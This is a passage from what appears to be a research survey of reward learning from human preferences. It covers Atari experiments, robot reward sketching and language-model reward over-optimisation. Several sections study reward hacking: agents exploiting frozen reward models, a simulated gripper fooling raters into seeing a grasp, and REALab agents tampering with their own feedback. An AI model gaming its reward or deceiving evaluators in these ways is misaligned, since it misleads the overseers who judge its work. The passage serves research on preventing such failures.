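| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
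| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. In the other seven games, its score ranged from 4% of the true-reward score (Seaquest) to 79% (Beamrider). The comparison slightly favours the true reward, because Hester and colleagues reported each agent's best stretch of three million steps, while the learned-reward scores are from after 50 million steps.

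Ibarz and colleagues object to the comparison for another reason. The DQfD agent saw the true score at every step, whereas their own agent had labels for less than 1% of its steps. They argue that a fair test would hide the score from DQfD on 99% of steps, and that DQfD would then do very badly, but they do not report this test. The true-reward column still helps measure how much of the score the reward model failed to pass on.

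Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help them in Hero. With demonstrations, they learned to play all three games, and automatic labels improved their scores further. Many clips in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye contain no points, so the oracle often labels a pair of clips a tie, and the reward model learns little. Automatic labels avoid this problem because they always mark one clip as better.

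Private Eye was the only game in which comparisons could hurt performance. Imitation alone scored about 43,000, and adding comparisons without automatic labels made the agent much worse. The paper reports beating imitation in every game but Private Eye in one place, and in seven of the nine games in others. The lower count applies to small amounts of feedback, about 1,000 comparisons.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 3,000 points, less than a tenth of the demonstrator's average. A better reward would not have closed most of that gap, since DQfD, which trained on the true score, reached only 4,640. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists scores of 9,352 and 12,437 for Agent57 and MEME, two later agents that also trained on the true score.

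In Q\*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and only 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Contractors' labels, which had failed in this game in 2017, worked about as well as the oracle's.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. None of the agents learned to surface. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this was because the agent had no information about when a game had ended, and because the penalty for ending one was smaller than what it could earn by staying down and shooting. Comparisons also give little information about how large a reward is. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, so the labels are the same. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include comparisons of both clips with others of intermediate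 value. The model did not learn that bringing the divers to the surface earns far more than shooting.

Hester and colleagues had encountered a related problem with hand-written rewards. Earlier agents usually trained on rewards clipped to at most 1, so an action worth 25,000 points in Private Eye counted the same as one worth 10. DQfD used the logarithm of the reward instead, which keeps large rewards larger than small ones. A reward model trained on comparisons can't do this, because comparisons don't record the size of rewards.

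The demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro and Breakout. The expert played Enduro poorly, and agents without demonstrations to copy did better. In Breakout, the best strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball along the top. The expert never did this, and automatic labels that preferred the expert's play lowered the score. The results also varied a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel by itself.

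Contractors' labels gave results similar to the oracle's in most games. They gave better results in Beamrider and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because of labelling mistakes and partly because contractors rewarded behaviour that the score did not.

### The "superhuman" claim

Ibarz and colleagues claim "strictly superhuman performance" in Pong and Enduro, and point out that even perfect imitation could not have achieved it. They base this on the demonstrator's scores. In Pong, the demonstrator lost by eight points on average and tied the best of three games, whereas the agent won by 19. In Enduro, the agent scored 1,200, while the demonstrator averaged 641 and scored 803 in the best game.

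By the same standard, Breakout should count too, because the agent's 85 is more than twice the tester's average of 38 and above the tester's best game, 79. Ibarz and colleagues do not include it, perhaps because the three runs varied so much.

The standard itself is weak because one person made all the recordings and was much better at some games than at others. Most Atari research compares agents with a professional player whose scores DeepMind researchers published in 2015. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints those scores for 26 games, including six from the 2018 set. The 2018 agent beat the professional's scores in Pong (14.6), Breakout (30.5), Hero (30,826) and, narrowly, Q\*bert (13,455), but fell short in Private Eye and Seaquest. The list does not include Enduro.

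Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, also reject this benchmark. They found that the median world record across 58 games is about 4,400% on a scale where random play is 0% and the professional player is 100%. The Breakout record is 864, ten times the 2018 agent's score. They also note that in easy games such as Enduro, an agent that never loses earns points roughly in proportion to the time it is allowed to play, so a higher total may partly reflect a longer game. The 2018 experiment supports a narrower claim, that an agent trained on comparisons can do better than the person who demonstrated the task. This is still important for the method, because it means the demonstrator's skill does not limit the agent's performance.

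### Comparison with the 2017 agent

Ibarz and colleagues both added demonstrations and changed the learning algorithm, and their comparison with the 2017 scores helps separate the two effects. An oracle provided all the labels used for these figures.

| Game | 2017 agent, 5,500 labels | 2018 agent without demonstrations, 6,800 labels | 2018 agent with demonstrations and automatic labels, 6,800 labels |
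|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 |

Changing the algorithm alone made a large difference. In Enduro, the 2017 agent scored nothing with the oracle's labels, while the 2018 agent scored 1,600 with the same kind of labels and no demonstrations. The earlier failure therefore had more to do with how the agent explored than with learning from comparisons. In Beamrider, the older algorithm scored more than three times as high as the newer one.

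Demonstrations clearly helped in only one of these six games, Q\*bert. The other large gains came in the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they were hard to explore. The average benefit over the nine games therefore depends heavily on which games are included, and a developer with an easy exploration problem might gain little from recording expert demonstrations.

More labels did not always help either. Without demonstrations, the 2018 agent scored higher with 3,400 labels than with 6,800 in both Beamrider (4,000 versus 3,000) and Q\*bert (7,800 versus 5,800). Each result comes from three runs, so some of these differences are probably noise.

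### Ideas that failed

Ibarz and colleagues list several other ideas that did not work, some of which aimed to get more out of each label. Because the policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the screen, the researchers tried letting them share part of their networks, but this made training unstable. So did a method for learning from unlabelled screens, which also did little to reduce the number of labels needed. Layers taken from a network already trained to classify photographs helped slightly in a few games. Asking the annotator to compare two clips from the demonstrations made no difference, and neither did giving the reward model the agent's actions as input along with the screen.

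The researchers also tried newer versions of Q-learning that predict a range of possible future rewards instead of a single value. These should have been less sensitive to the scale of the reward, but training never became stable.

Gradually removing the margin loss during training was meant to free the agent from a poor demonstrator. This raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent needed the expert for the whole run in those two harder games but would have done better without the expert in Enduro, so a fixed schedule could not suit all three.

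A bug exposed another weakness, the agent's sensitivity to small visual differences. For a while, the black box covering the score was in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than on the agent's own screens. People would barely notice this, but it cut the agent's scores to zero in the games where it relied most on demonstrations. Adding noise and other safeguards to make the agent less sensitive significantly lowered its performance. This sensitivity would be a serious problem outside a simulator, where a recording never exactly matches what the agent sees.

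### Later ways of combining demonstrations and preferences

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) write in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that training on demonstrations and then refining the result with comparisons has become the standard approach, and that developers often train language models in this order. In robotics, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward and then chose questions to refine the estimate. In simulations, this took significantly fewer questions than a method that used only comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) developed the same idea in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* and also selected questions that people find easy to answer.

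Brown and colleagues argue that the two-stage order wastes information, because an agent may forget what it learned from the demonstrations or never use it. Their method, LEOPARD, trains the reward model on both demonstrations and preferences throughout. It ranks every good demonstration above anything the agent does at any point in training, whereas the automatic labels in the 2018 experiment covered only the agent's earliest clips. On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs for each result, LEOPARD beat a standard pipeline of demonstrations followed by preferences. No mixture of feedback was best on all four tasks, and demonstrations alone did best on two.

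The demonstrations in these tests came from agents trained on the true reward, so no demonstrator played worse than the learner. This matters for the comparison with Atari because in a game like Enduro the agent soon overtakes the expert, so always ranking the expert above the agent would be a mistake.

Automatic labels have also been used to train language models. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) has a model answer a set of prompts, then trains it to prefer the human-written answers to its own. This is repeated with each new version of the model and needs no further human labels. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that as the model's answers come to resemble the human ones, the difference it learns from disappears. Human comparisons avoid this problem, because a person can still prefer one of two answers when both are better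 than the demonstration.

Two papers from October 2026 each try to remove one of the two kinds of human input. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* uses demonstrations without an annotator. It measures how much progress a robot makes in each clip, judged against recordings of the task, and prefers the clip with more progress. *SPEAR* addresses the same exploration problem as Ibarz and colleagues without demonstrations. A model that processes images and text writes a rough reward for getting near the object, lining up with it and touching it. The robot trains on this reward while the system collects comparisons, then switches to the reward learned from those comparisons when its score stops improving.

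## How agents exploited the learned rewards in Atari

A reward model can predict people's choices between clips and still give high rewards to behaviour nobody wants. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong in 2017 when they collected all the labels at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

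Christiano and colleagues blamed the way an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. The early labels compared clips of an agent that could barely play, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so the clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of winning. An agent that returned every ball then had little more to gain from the learned reward. Labels comparing the endless rallies with winning shots could have taught the model the missing part. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, and claimed that this prevents an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

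Feedback throughout training cannot correct a mistake that the raters keep making. In its 2017 post, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters saw a flat picture and were fooled. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. More labels from the old camera view would not have helped, because the raters would have kept approving. The reward model matched the raters' mistaken judgment in this case, whereas in Pong it failed to match what a rater would have said about the rallies.

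### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model still needs new feedback. For each of their nine Atari games, they froze the reward model from the best run with 6,800 labels and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should have had the easier job, because its goal was fixed from the start and the reward model had already helped to produce a good player. The original agent had started with a reward model trained on only the first few hundred labels, and had to adapt whenever that model changed.

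The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that trained with online feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training in these three games, the model's predicted total reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The agents had found loopholes in the reward model, which gave high scores to behaviour that earned few points in the game.

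Because a fixed reward model gave no advantage in the test, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that training the agent and the reward model together does no harm in itself. They also argued that online feedback closes loopholes as they appear. Once an exploit takes up a significant share of the agent's play, the annotator sees clips of it and can mark them as worse than other clips, so that the next update of the reward model lowers their reward. They compared this process to adversarial training, in which researchers train a network on inputs designed to fool it.

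Annotators see an exploit sooner when they label clips more often. Near the end of a full run, the system drew about ten clips from every 100,000 steps. If an exploit fills 1% of the agent's play, the chance that at least one of those clips shows it is about one in ten, and if it fills half, the chance is almost 100%. An exploit can therefore spread for a while before it affects the labels. During online training, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. But they found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, so they called online feedback "effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games".

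They described the method as keeping a human in the training loop, but the synthetic oracle gave the labels in the runs that produced the frozen models. The oracle reads the game score, so an exploit cannot fool it the way the gripper fooled people. The test is good evidence that accurate online labels repair loopholes, but the runs with contractors gave some reason to doubt that people would supply labels accurate enough to do so.

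### How closely the learned reward followed the score

An agent can score low because the reward model fits its labels badly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, the rater may also make mistakes or want something different from what the game rewards. To separate these causes, Ibarz and colleagues froze a successful agent and its reward model, then added up the learned reward and the true reward over stretches of play lasting 25 steps, the length of one clip, and 1,000 steps, a little over a minute. If the learned reward were perfect, plotting one total against the other would give a straight line. The line's slope and height would not matter, because comparisons do not determine the reward's scale.

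With the oracle's labels, the learned and true rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, and better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A label applies to a whole clip, so the reward model can place a reward a second too early and still predict the right choice. Over a minute of ordinary play, this error hardly changes the total, but it matters when an agent learns to collect the early reward without doing what earns the points. Suppose the reward model rewards walking towards a key because clips that show this usually end with the player picking it up. An agent could then collect reward repeatedly by walking up to the key and backing away. Ibarz and colleagues thought this imprecise timing made the learned reward exploitable in some games. Comparisons also convey the size of rewards poorly, which was another weakness, as in Seaquest.

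The plots of learned reward against game score could not rule out loopholes, because they covered only the play of the agent that had trained alongside the reward model. A new agent could go to places and try things that this agent had avoided. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the oracle's labels followed the score well, yet this was one of the three games in which a new agent exploited a frozen reward model.

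The reward model's fit to its own labels was no better as a warning sign. The loss has a minimum set by the number of ties, because the best prediction for a tie is one half. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss came fairly close to that minimum. In Enduro it stayed at more than four times the minimum, yet the agent played well. Points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, so the oracle labels one clip as better even when the two differ by a single point. The reward model missed these tiny differences but learned the important events, such as crashes. Rahtz had run into the same problem when he rebuilt the 2017 system.

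### Errors that came from people

The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but many of their labels looked more like attempts to teach. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The resulting agent was passive, since a player who does nothing takes few risks. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent discovered that it could sometimes benefit from missing the ball, because the game then restarted with one that was easy to hit.

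Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, although it might have been expected to help in games where points are hard to find by chance. Ibarz and colleagues note that James MacGlashan and colleagues had argued in 2017 that people are bad at shaping rewards, that is, at giving partial credit for steps towards a goal.

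People sometimes shape rewards well. Partial credit for catching up with traffic explains the human-trained agent's success at Enduro in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues thought something similar probably explained why human labels beat the oracle's in Beamrider. Enduro may be a forgiving case because a car that keeps gaining on the traffic eventually overtakes it, so the partial credit and the score favour the same behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, a player can avoid dying indefinitely without getting any closer to scoring a point.

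Contractors also made plain mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong labels at various rates. Error rates like the contractors' made little difference in most games but significantly lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge. Few clips in that game contain any points, so a wrong label on one that does probably has a larger effect.

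Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but extra labels reinforce a shared preference for hitting the ball. The frequency of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm human labels do. The evidence on particular games is thin, though, because each comparison of learned and true reward had only one run with human labels.

### Tampering with the feedback itself

In the Atari experiments, the agents could influence the labels only through their play. An agent outside a game might also be able to alter the feedback before it reaches the learning algorithm. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied this problem at DeepMind with *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change its reward by pushing a block. The task was to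 collect apples. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and scored an average of 1.0, against 14.8 for an agent whose feedback was out of reach. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector did not help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Decoupled approval reduced tampering by having the agent choose two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from the feedback on the second. If the action it carries out shifts a block, this changes the feedback on the independently chosen second action, so on average the tampering does not reinforce pushing blocks. Two versions of this agent tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and scored 13.7 and 11.9. The agent with secure feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. The method assumes that tampering shifts the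 feedback on every possible action by the same amount, and that whoever gives approval can foresee an action's long-term consequences. The first assumption would fail if the agent misled a person about one particular action.

### Later tests of frozen reward models

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues used synthetic labels and simpler tasks to study why reward models fail the frozen-model test from 2018. On the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model was learning, up to eight million steps in total. With more training, the original agent improved, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse.

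They suspect that the mixture of clips was the cause. An agent that practises a lot between rounds of labelling soon produces mostly good clips, so the labels contain little information about how to get from bad movement to good movement. A new agent starts with bad movement, where the reward model guides it poorly. This would also explain how a reward model can work for the agent it was trained alongside but not for a new one, since the original agent moved badly early on, when the labels covered that kind of movement.

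In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues studied places the original agent seldom visited. The agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and earned reward for staying in one half. A single reward network wrongly gave high rewards to some squares in the other half, and while some new agents did better than the original, almost as many did much worse. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the networks rarely made the same errors in unfamiliar squares. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agent, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the improvement.

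Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, which may have made their frozen models easier to exploit, but they did not test this. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the failures in complex games have the same cause as those in their small experiments. In another grid world, extra practice did not make retraining worse.

Their results count against Leike and colleagues' claim that reward modeling lets researchers switch to a better learning algorithm and keep the reward model. An agent with a new algorithm starts untrained and will probably need new feedback. McKinney and colleagues argue that if the reward model works only for the agent it trained, the method has learned a policy, and the reward function was just an aid in learning it.

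Repeated training does not always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a faulty reward function. New agents trained on the corrected functions did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for many more steps than the method had used during the correction.

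### Over-optimisation in language models

Most of the later evidence comes from language models, where developers use the same method on a much larger scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a model's true quality changes as training raises its score from a reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained language models to score well on the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

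They expressed the result as a formula. Let d be the distance that training has moved the language model from its starting point, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the KL divergence). The gold score after reinforcement learning is then approximately

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score starts at zero by definition. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and is back at zero when d is 7.4. Further training makes the language model worse than it was before it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons postpone the decline, and below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing.

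The formula predicts that online feedback, in which developers train a new reward model on fresh comparisons k times at equal distances, adds βd ln k to the gold score. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 7.4 from zero to 5.1 and move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 10.9. Fresh feedback therefore delays the decline but does not prevent it. It also does not reduce the error from random noise in the reward model, which makes some answers look better than they are. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

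Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran repeated rounds of feedback and training on small language models, with a larger reward model supplying the preferences in place of people. The reward models became harder to exploit with each round, but the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four under every training setup they tried. Keeping all the old comparisons, as the Atari systems had done from the start, worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original language model was safe but limited how far training could go. Continuing from the latest model often failed to undo early over-optimisation, whereas the Atari agents that trained online recovered from their temporary drops. This supports a weaker claim than the one from 2018, namely that online feedback makes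 exploitation rarer and milder, to a degree that depends on how the training uses it.

The closest parallel to the frozen Atari test is in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). Its reward was learned from human demonstrations and scored answers on eight features, including length. When the researchers froze the reward, the language model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), far from the length of the human answers. By the end, the frozen reward almost always ranked the model's answers above the human ones. Refitting the reward to the model's latest answers suppressed this shortcut, even though length was still a feature.

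The speed of exploitation affects how much feedback training needs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small language model to write short stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. When another copy of the small model graded the stories, the expert's scores rose and then fell within a few hundred steps. At their peak, they had improved only 8% as much as when the model was trained directly on the expert's scores. Regularly updating the grader with the expert's written critiques raised this to about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training. A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was exploited sooner than one updated with critiques. This is discouraging for simple feedback such as the left, right or tie of the Atari work, which carries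 even less information than a number, although the experiment did not test comparisons.

Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so in some of their experiments they checked the expert's scores every 50 steps and stopped as soon as these fell. These checks used up much of the expert's time. Ibarz and colleagues could follow the true score throughout because a game displays it, but a developer without such a score has to spend an expert's time to get the same information.

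These language-model experiments all use a stand-in for the human judge, so they can measure only how far a reward model departs from that judge. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments leave out the gap between what a judge approves and what people intend, and mention the gripper as an example. In Atari, accurate labels on the agent's latest behaviour corrected the reward model, but because of this gap, such labels may not be accurate.

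Researchers were still looking for additional safeguards in October 2026. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Guerreiro (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When training used only a preference reward model, the reward score kept rising while results on outside tests eventually declined. Habits that the reward model favoured spread to most answers, and even to the written reasoning before them, which the reward model did not explicitly score. Guerreiro then had another language model regularly read the latest answers and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. This allowed training to continue for longer, with better results. The penalties still helped after the reward model had been trained on examples of those habits.

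## Learned rewards for language instructions and real robots, 2018–2019

In Atari, each game had one goal, and researchers trained a separate reward model for each game. An agent that follows instructions gets a new goal with each new instruction, so its reward function has to interpret language as well as judge behaviour. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues use the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any direction, with blue blocks scattered around it, and a hand-written reward function would have to accept every correct version and reject everything else. The researchers instead trained a network to recognise the finished result.

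### Learning from examples of finished tasks

Their method is called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). Its reward model receives an instruction and a picture of the world, and estimates the probability D that the picture shows the instruction carried out. The agent gets a reward of 1 on every step where D is above one half, and 0 on every other step. The reward model learns from two sources:

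- **Positive examples** come from a fixed collection that pairs instructions with goal states, which are situations that fulfil them. The loss on each is −ln D, so training raises D.
- **Negative examples** are states that the agent itself reaches, paired with the instruction it was following. The loss on each is −ln(1 − D), so training lowers D.

If the agent finds a state that does not fulfil its instruction but for which D is 0.9, it will keep returning there for the reward, and copies of that state will soon fill the store of negative examples. Each copy initially adds a loss of −ln(1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.3, which training reduces by lowering D. AGILE makes this correction automatically, whereas in the Atari experiments it had to wait until an annotator happened to see the exploit.

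The idea comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method in which a network learns to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour the network classifies as the expert's. GAIL's network takes both states and actions as input, but AGILE's takes only states, so the reward cannot depend on how the agent got there. Leike and colleagues, who list AGILE among the early prototypes of reward modeling, describe the general aim as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

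### Successes that count as failures

As the agent improves, more of the states it reaches fulfil the instruction, but they are still stored as negative examples. The reward model then learns to give correct results low scores, and the agent gets worse.

Bahdanau and colleagues dealt with this by ranking the agent's states by D and discarding the highest-ranked ones as probable successes. Keeping only the lowest 25% as negative examples worked best. When they kept more, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. The filter is crude because it discards the reward model's worst mistakes along with the agent's successes. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that keeping too few states would remove the most informative negative examples, and advise tuning the share for each task. Tuning requires some way of measuring success, which a task without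 a hand-written reward lacks unless people judge the results.

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Żołna, Saharia, Bahdanau and colleagues measured how much harm the mislabelled successes do. They trained agents on complete demonstrations in BabyAI, another grid world with instructions. On the hardest task, putting one named object next to another, a version of GAIL with about 3,900 demonstrations succeeded in 26.9% of episodes. When the researchers used the true reward to remove successes from the negative examples, the rate rose to 66.7%.

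That was only a diagnostic test, since an agent with access to the true reward does not need a learned one. The practical remedy was to pair each of the agent's recordings with a wrong instruction. A recording in which the agent puts a green ball next to a red key may be a success for the instruction it was given, but it is almost certainly a failure for "put the blue ball next to the blue key". With this change and a second reward for recognising when a task is finished, the success rate was 98.2%. The comparison did not include the 2018 filter, so it doesn't show how much harm the filter had prevented.

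Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, propose a statistical remedy that treats the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. If every state is scored as a failure, the failures' part of the loss equals the loss on all the agent's states minus η times the loss on the expert's states. The method doesn't require labels for the agent's states, but someone has to choose η. In a simulated lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while the network classified everything as a failure at low values and as a success at high values. The true share also rises as the agent improves, and Xu and Denil left open how to choose η without trying several values.

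### Results in the grid world

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a 5-by-5 grid with circles, triangles and squares in three colours. The agent moves around, picks up blocks and puts them down. One set of tasks had 990 possible instructions about position, such as putting a red circle directly north of a blue square. The instructions were expressions in a formal language, and a program generated the example goal states. The researchers could also write a true reward function for these tasks and compare the learned reward with it.

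The AGILE agent, which used the learned reward, succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent with the true reward reached 99.9% when it also practised predicting rewards, but without that practice it learned more slowly than the AGILE agent. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the reward model's early mistakes helped by giving the agent something to learn from before it could do the task properly. The model's false positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on the filter, and the reward became stricter as the model improved.

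In a test of generalisation, the agent did as well on the 10% of instructions left out of training as on the rest. The test was fairly easy because the standard network had a separate module for each word and assembled them according to the structure of the instruction, so an unseen instruction was a new arrangement of familiar modules. A network that read the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols reached 97.5% on the full set of tasks, so the method does not depend on the modular design.

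In another test, Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of them were still possible. The researchers then froze the reward model and let the agent practise in the changed world, which raised its success rate to 69.3%. This test was milder than the frozen-model experiments in Atari, where a new agent trained from scratch. It shows that a frozen reward model can help an agent adapt to a moderate change, though this agent recovered less than half of its lost performance.

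The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function for the last set of tasks. The agent had to arrange four blocks into one of nine forms, such as a line, a circle or a "snake", sometimes in a given colour. About 390 million states count as correct, and the reward model trained on 100,000 of them, about 0.03%. The researchers trained ten agents, picked the one that scored best on its own learned reward, and judged 200 of its episodes by eye. It succeeded in 58% of them. The rate was 92% with only the four necessary blocks on the grid, but 24% with four more blocks of another colour, because the extra blocks got in the way and the agent could not recover. Without a true reward, the researchers also could not directly measure how many of the reward model's judgements were correct.

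These 200 verdicts were the only human judgements in the experiment. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that in a real application people could find or label pictures of goal states. The number of examples would then matter, because in the first set of tasks the agent needed about 130,000 for its best performance and reached only about 60% with 8,000. Labelling 100,000 pictures at ten seconds each would take a person about 280 hours, roughly thirty times the 9.1 hours of labelling in the longest Atari schedule of 2018.

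### Sketching progress on a recorded episode

A robot arm cannot practise faster than real time. The arm in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019) took ten actions a second, so a run of 50 million steps, as long as those in the Atari experiments, would take 58 days without a pause. The DeepMind researchers therefore stored everything the robot did and reused it for each new task. They collected more than 400 hours of recordings of people controlling the arm remotely, of earlier agents, and of a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it.

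The recordings had no rewards, and rewards for one task are no use for another. Reward sketching is a quick way for people to supply them. An annotator moves a cursor through the video of one episode and draws a curve whose height, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot is to finishing the task at each moment. The curve enters a green band at the top when the task is complete. In a stacking episode, the curve might rise as the gripper closes on the green block, drop when the block slips, and reach the green band once the block rests on the red one.

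| Task | Sketched episodes | Episodes in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a green object | 894 | 37,900 |
| Stack a green object on a red one | 1,201 | the same 37,900 |
| Lift a cloth | 585 | 36,500 |

The annotators, whom Cabi and colleagues call human experts, could label hundreds of frames a minute. The three tasks together had 2,680 sketched episodes of up to 200 frames each. At 300 frames a minute, labeling them would take up to about 30 hours.

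### Why the moments come from one episode

The 2017 raters compared two clips from different parts of an agent's experience. This is harder with a robot, because each attempt starts with different objects in different places. If the robot lifts a large block from the middle of the basket in one clip and fails to grip a small one in the corner in the other, the rater cannot easily tell whether the robot acted better in the first or just had an easier start. A fair comparison would require putting the objects back in the same places before each attempt, which is impossible for attempts already recorded.

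Two moments in the same episode share their objects, lighting, camera position and starting point, so the main difference between them is how far the robot has got. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team made the same argument when it asked people to mark moments within an episode. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the team added that identical starts would not keep two attempts comparable in long tasks, because the attempts soon diverge.

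Cabi and colleagues say that sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments, such as handling objects, but not tasks in which speed matters or movements repeat. A walking robot returns to the same pose with every stride, so no frame is closer to the goal than the frame one stride earlier. Comparisons of short clips worked well for simulated running in 2017, and the 2025 method SENIOR used them on real robots.

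### How the reward model learns from a sketch

Annotators agreed well about which of two moments in an episode was better, but were often inconsistent in how high they drew the curve overall. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on the order of the frames instead of on the sketched values. The ranking loss applies to any two frames from one episode whose sketched values differ by more than 0.2. If r is the reward that the model gives a frame, the loss is

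max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

so it is zero only when the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher. Suppose the annotator drew one frame at 0.3 and a later one at 0.6, and the model gives them 0.50 and 0.45. The loss is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.15. If training changes the rewards to 0.45 and 0.60, the loss is zero, even though neither matches the sketch.

Ranking alone would leave different episodes without a common scale, so a second loss, with ten times the weight, provides one. It counts frames with a sketched reward above 0.85 as successes and penalizes predicted rewards below 0.9 for them. For frames sketched below 0.85, it penalizes predicted rewards above 0.7. A successful frame with a predicted reward of 0.8 adds 10 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 1 to the total loss.

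### Reusing old recordings

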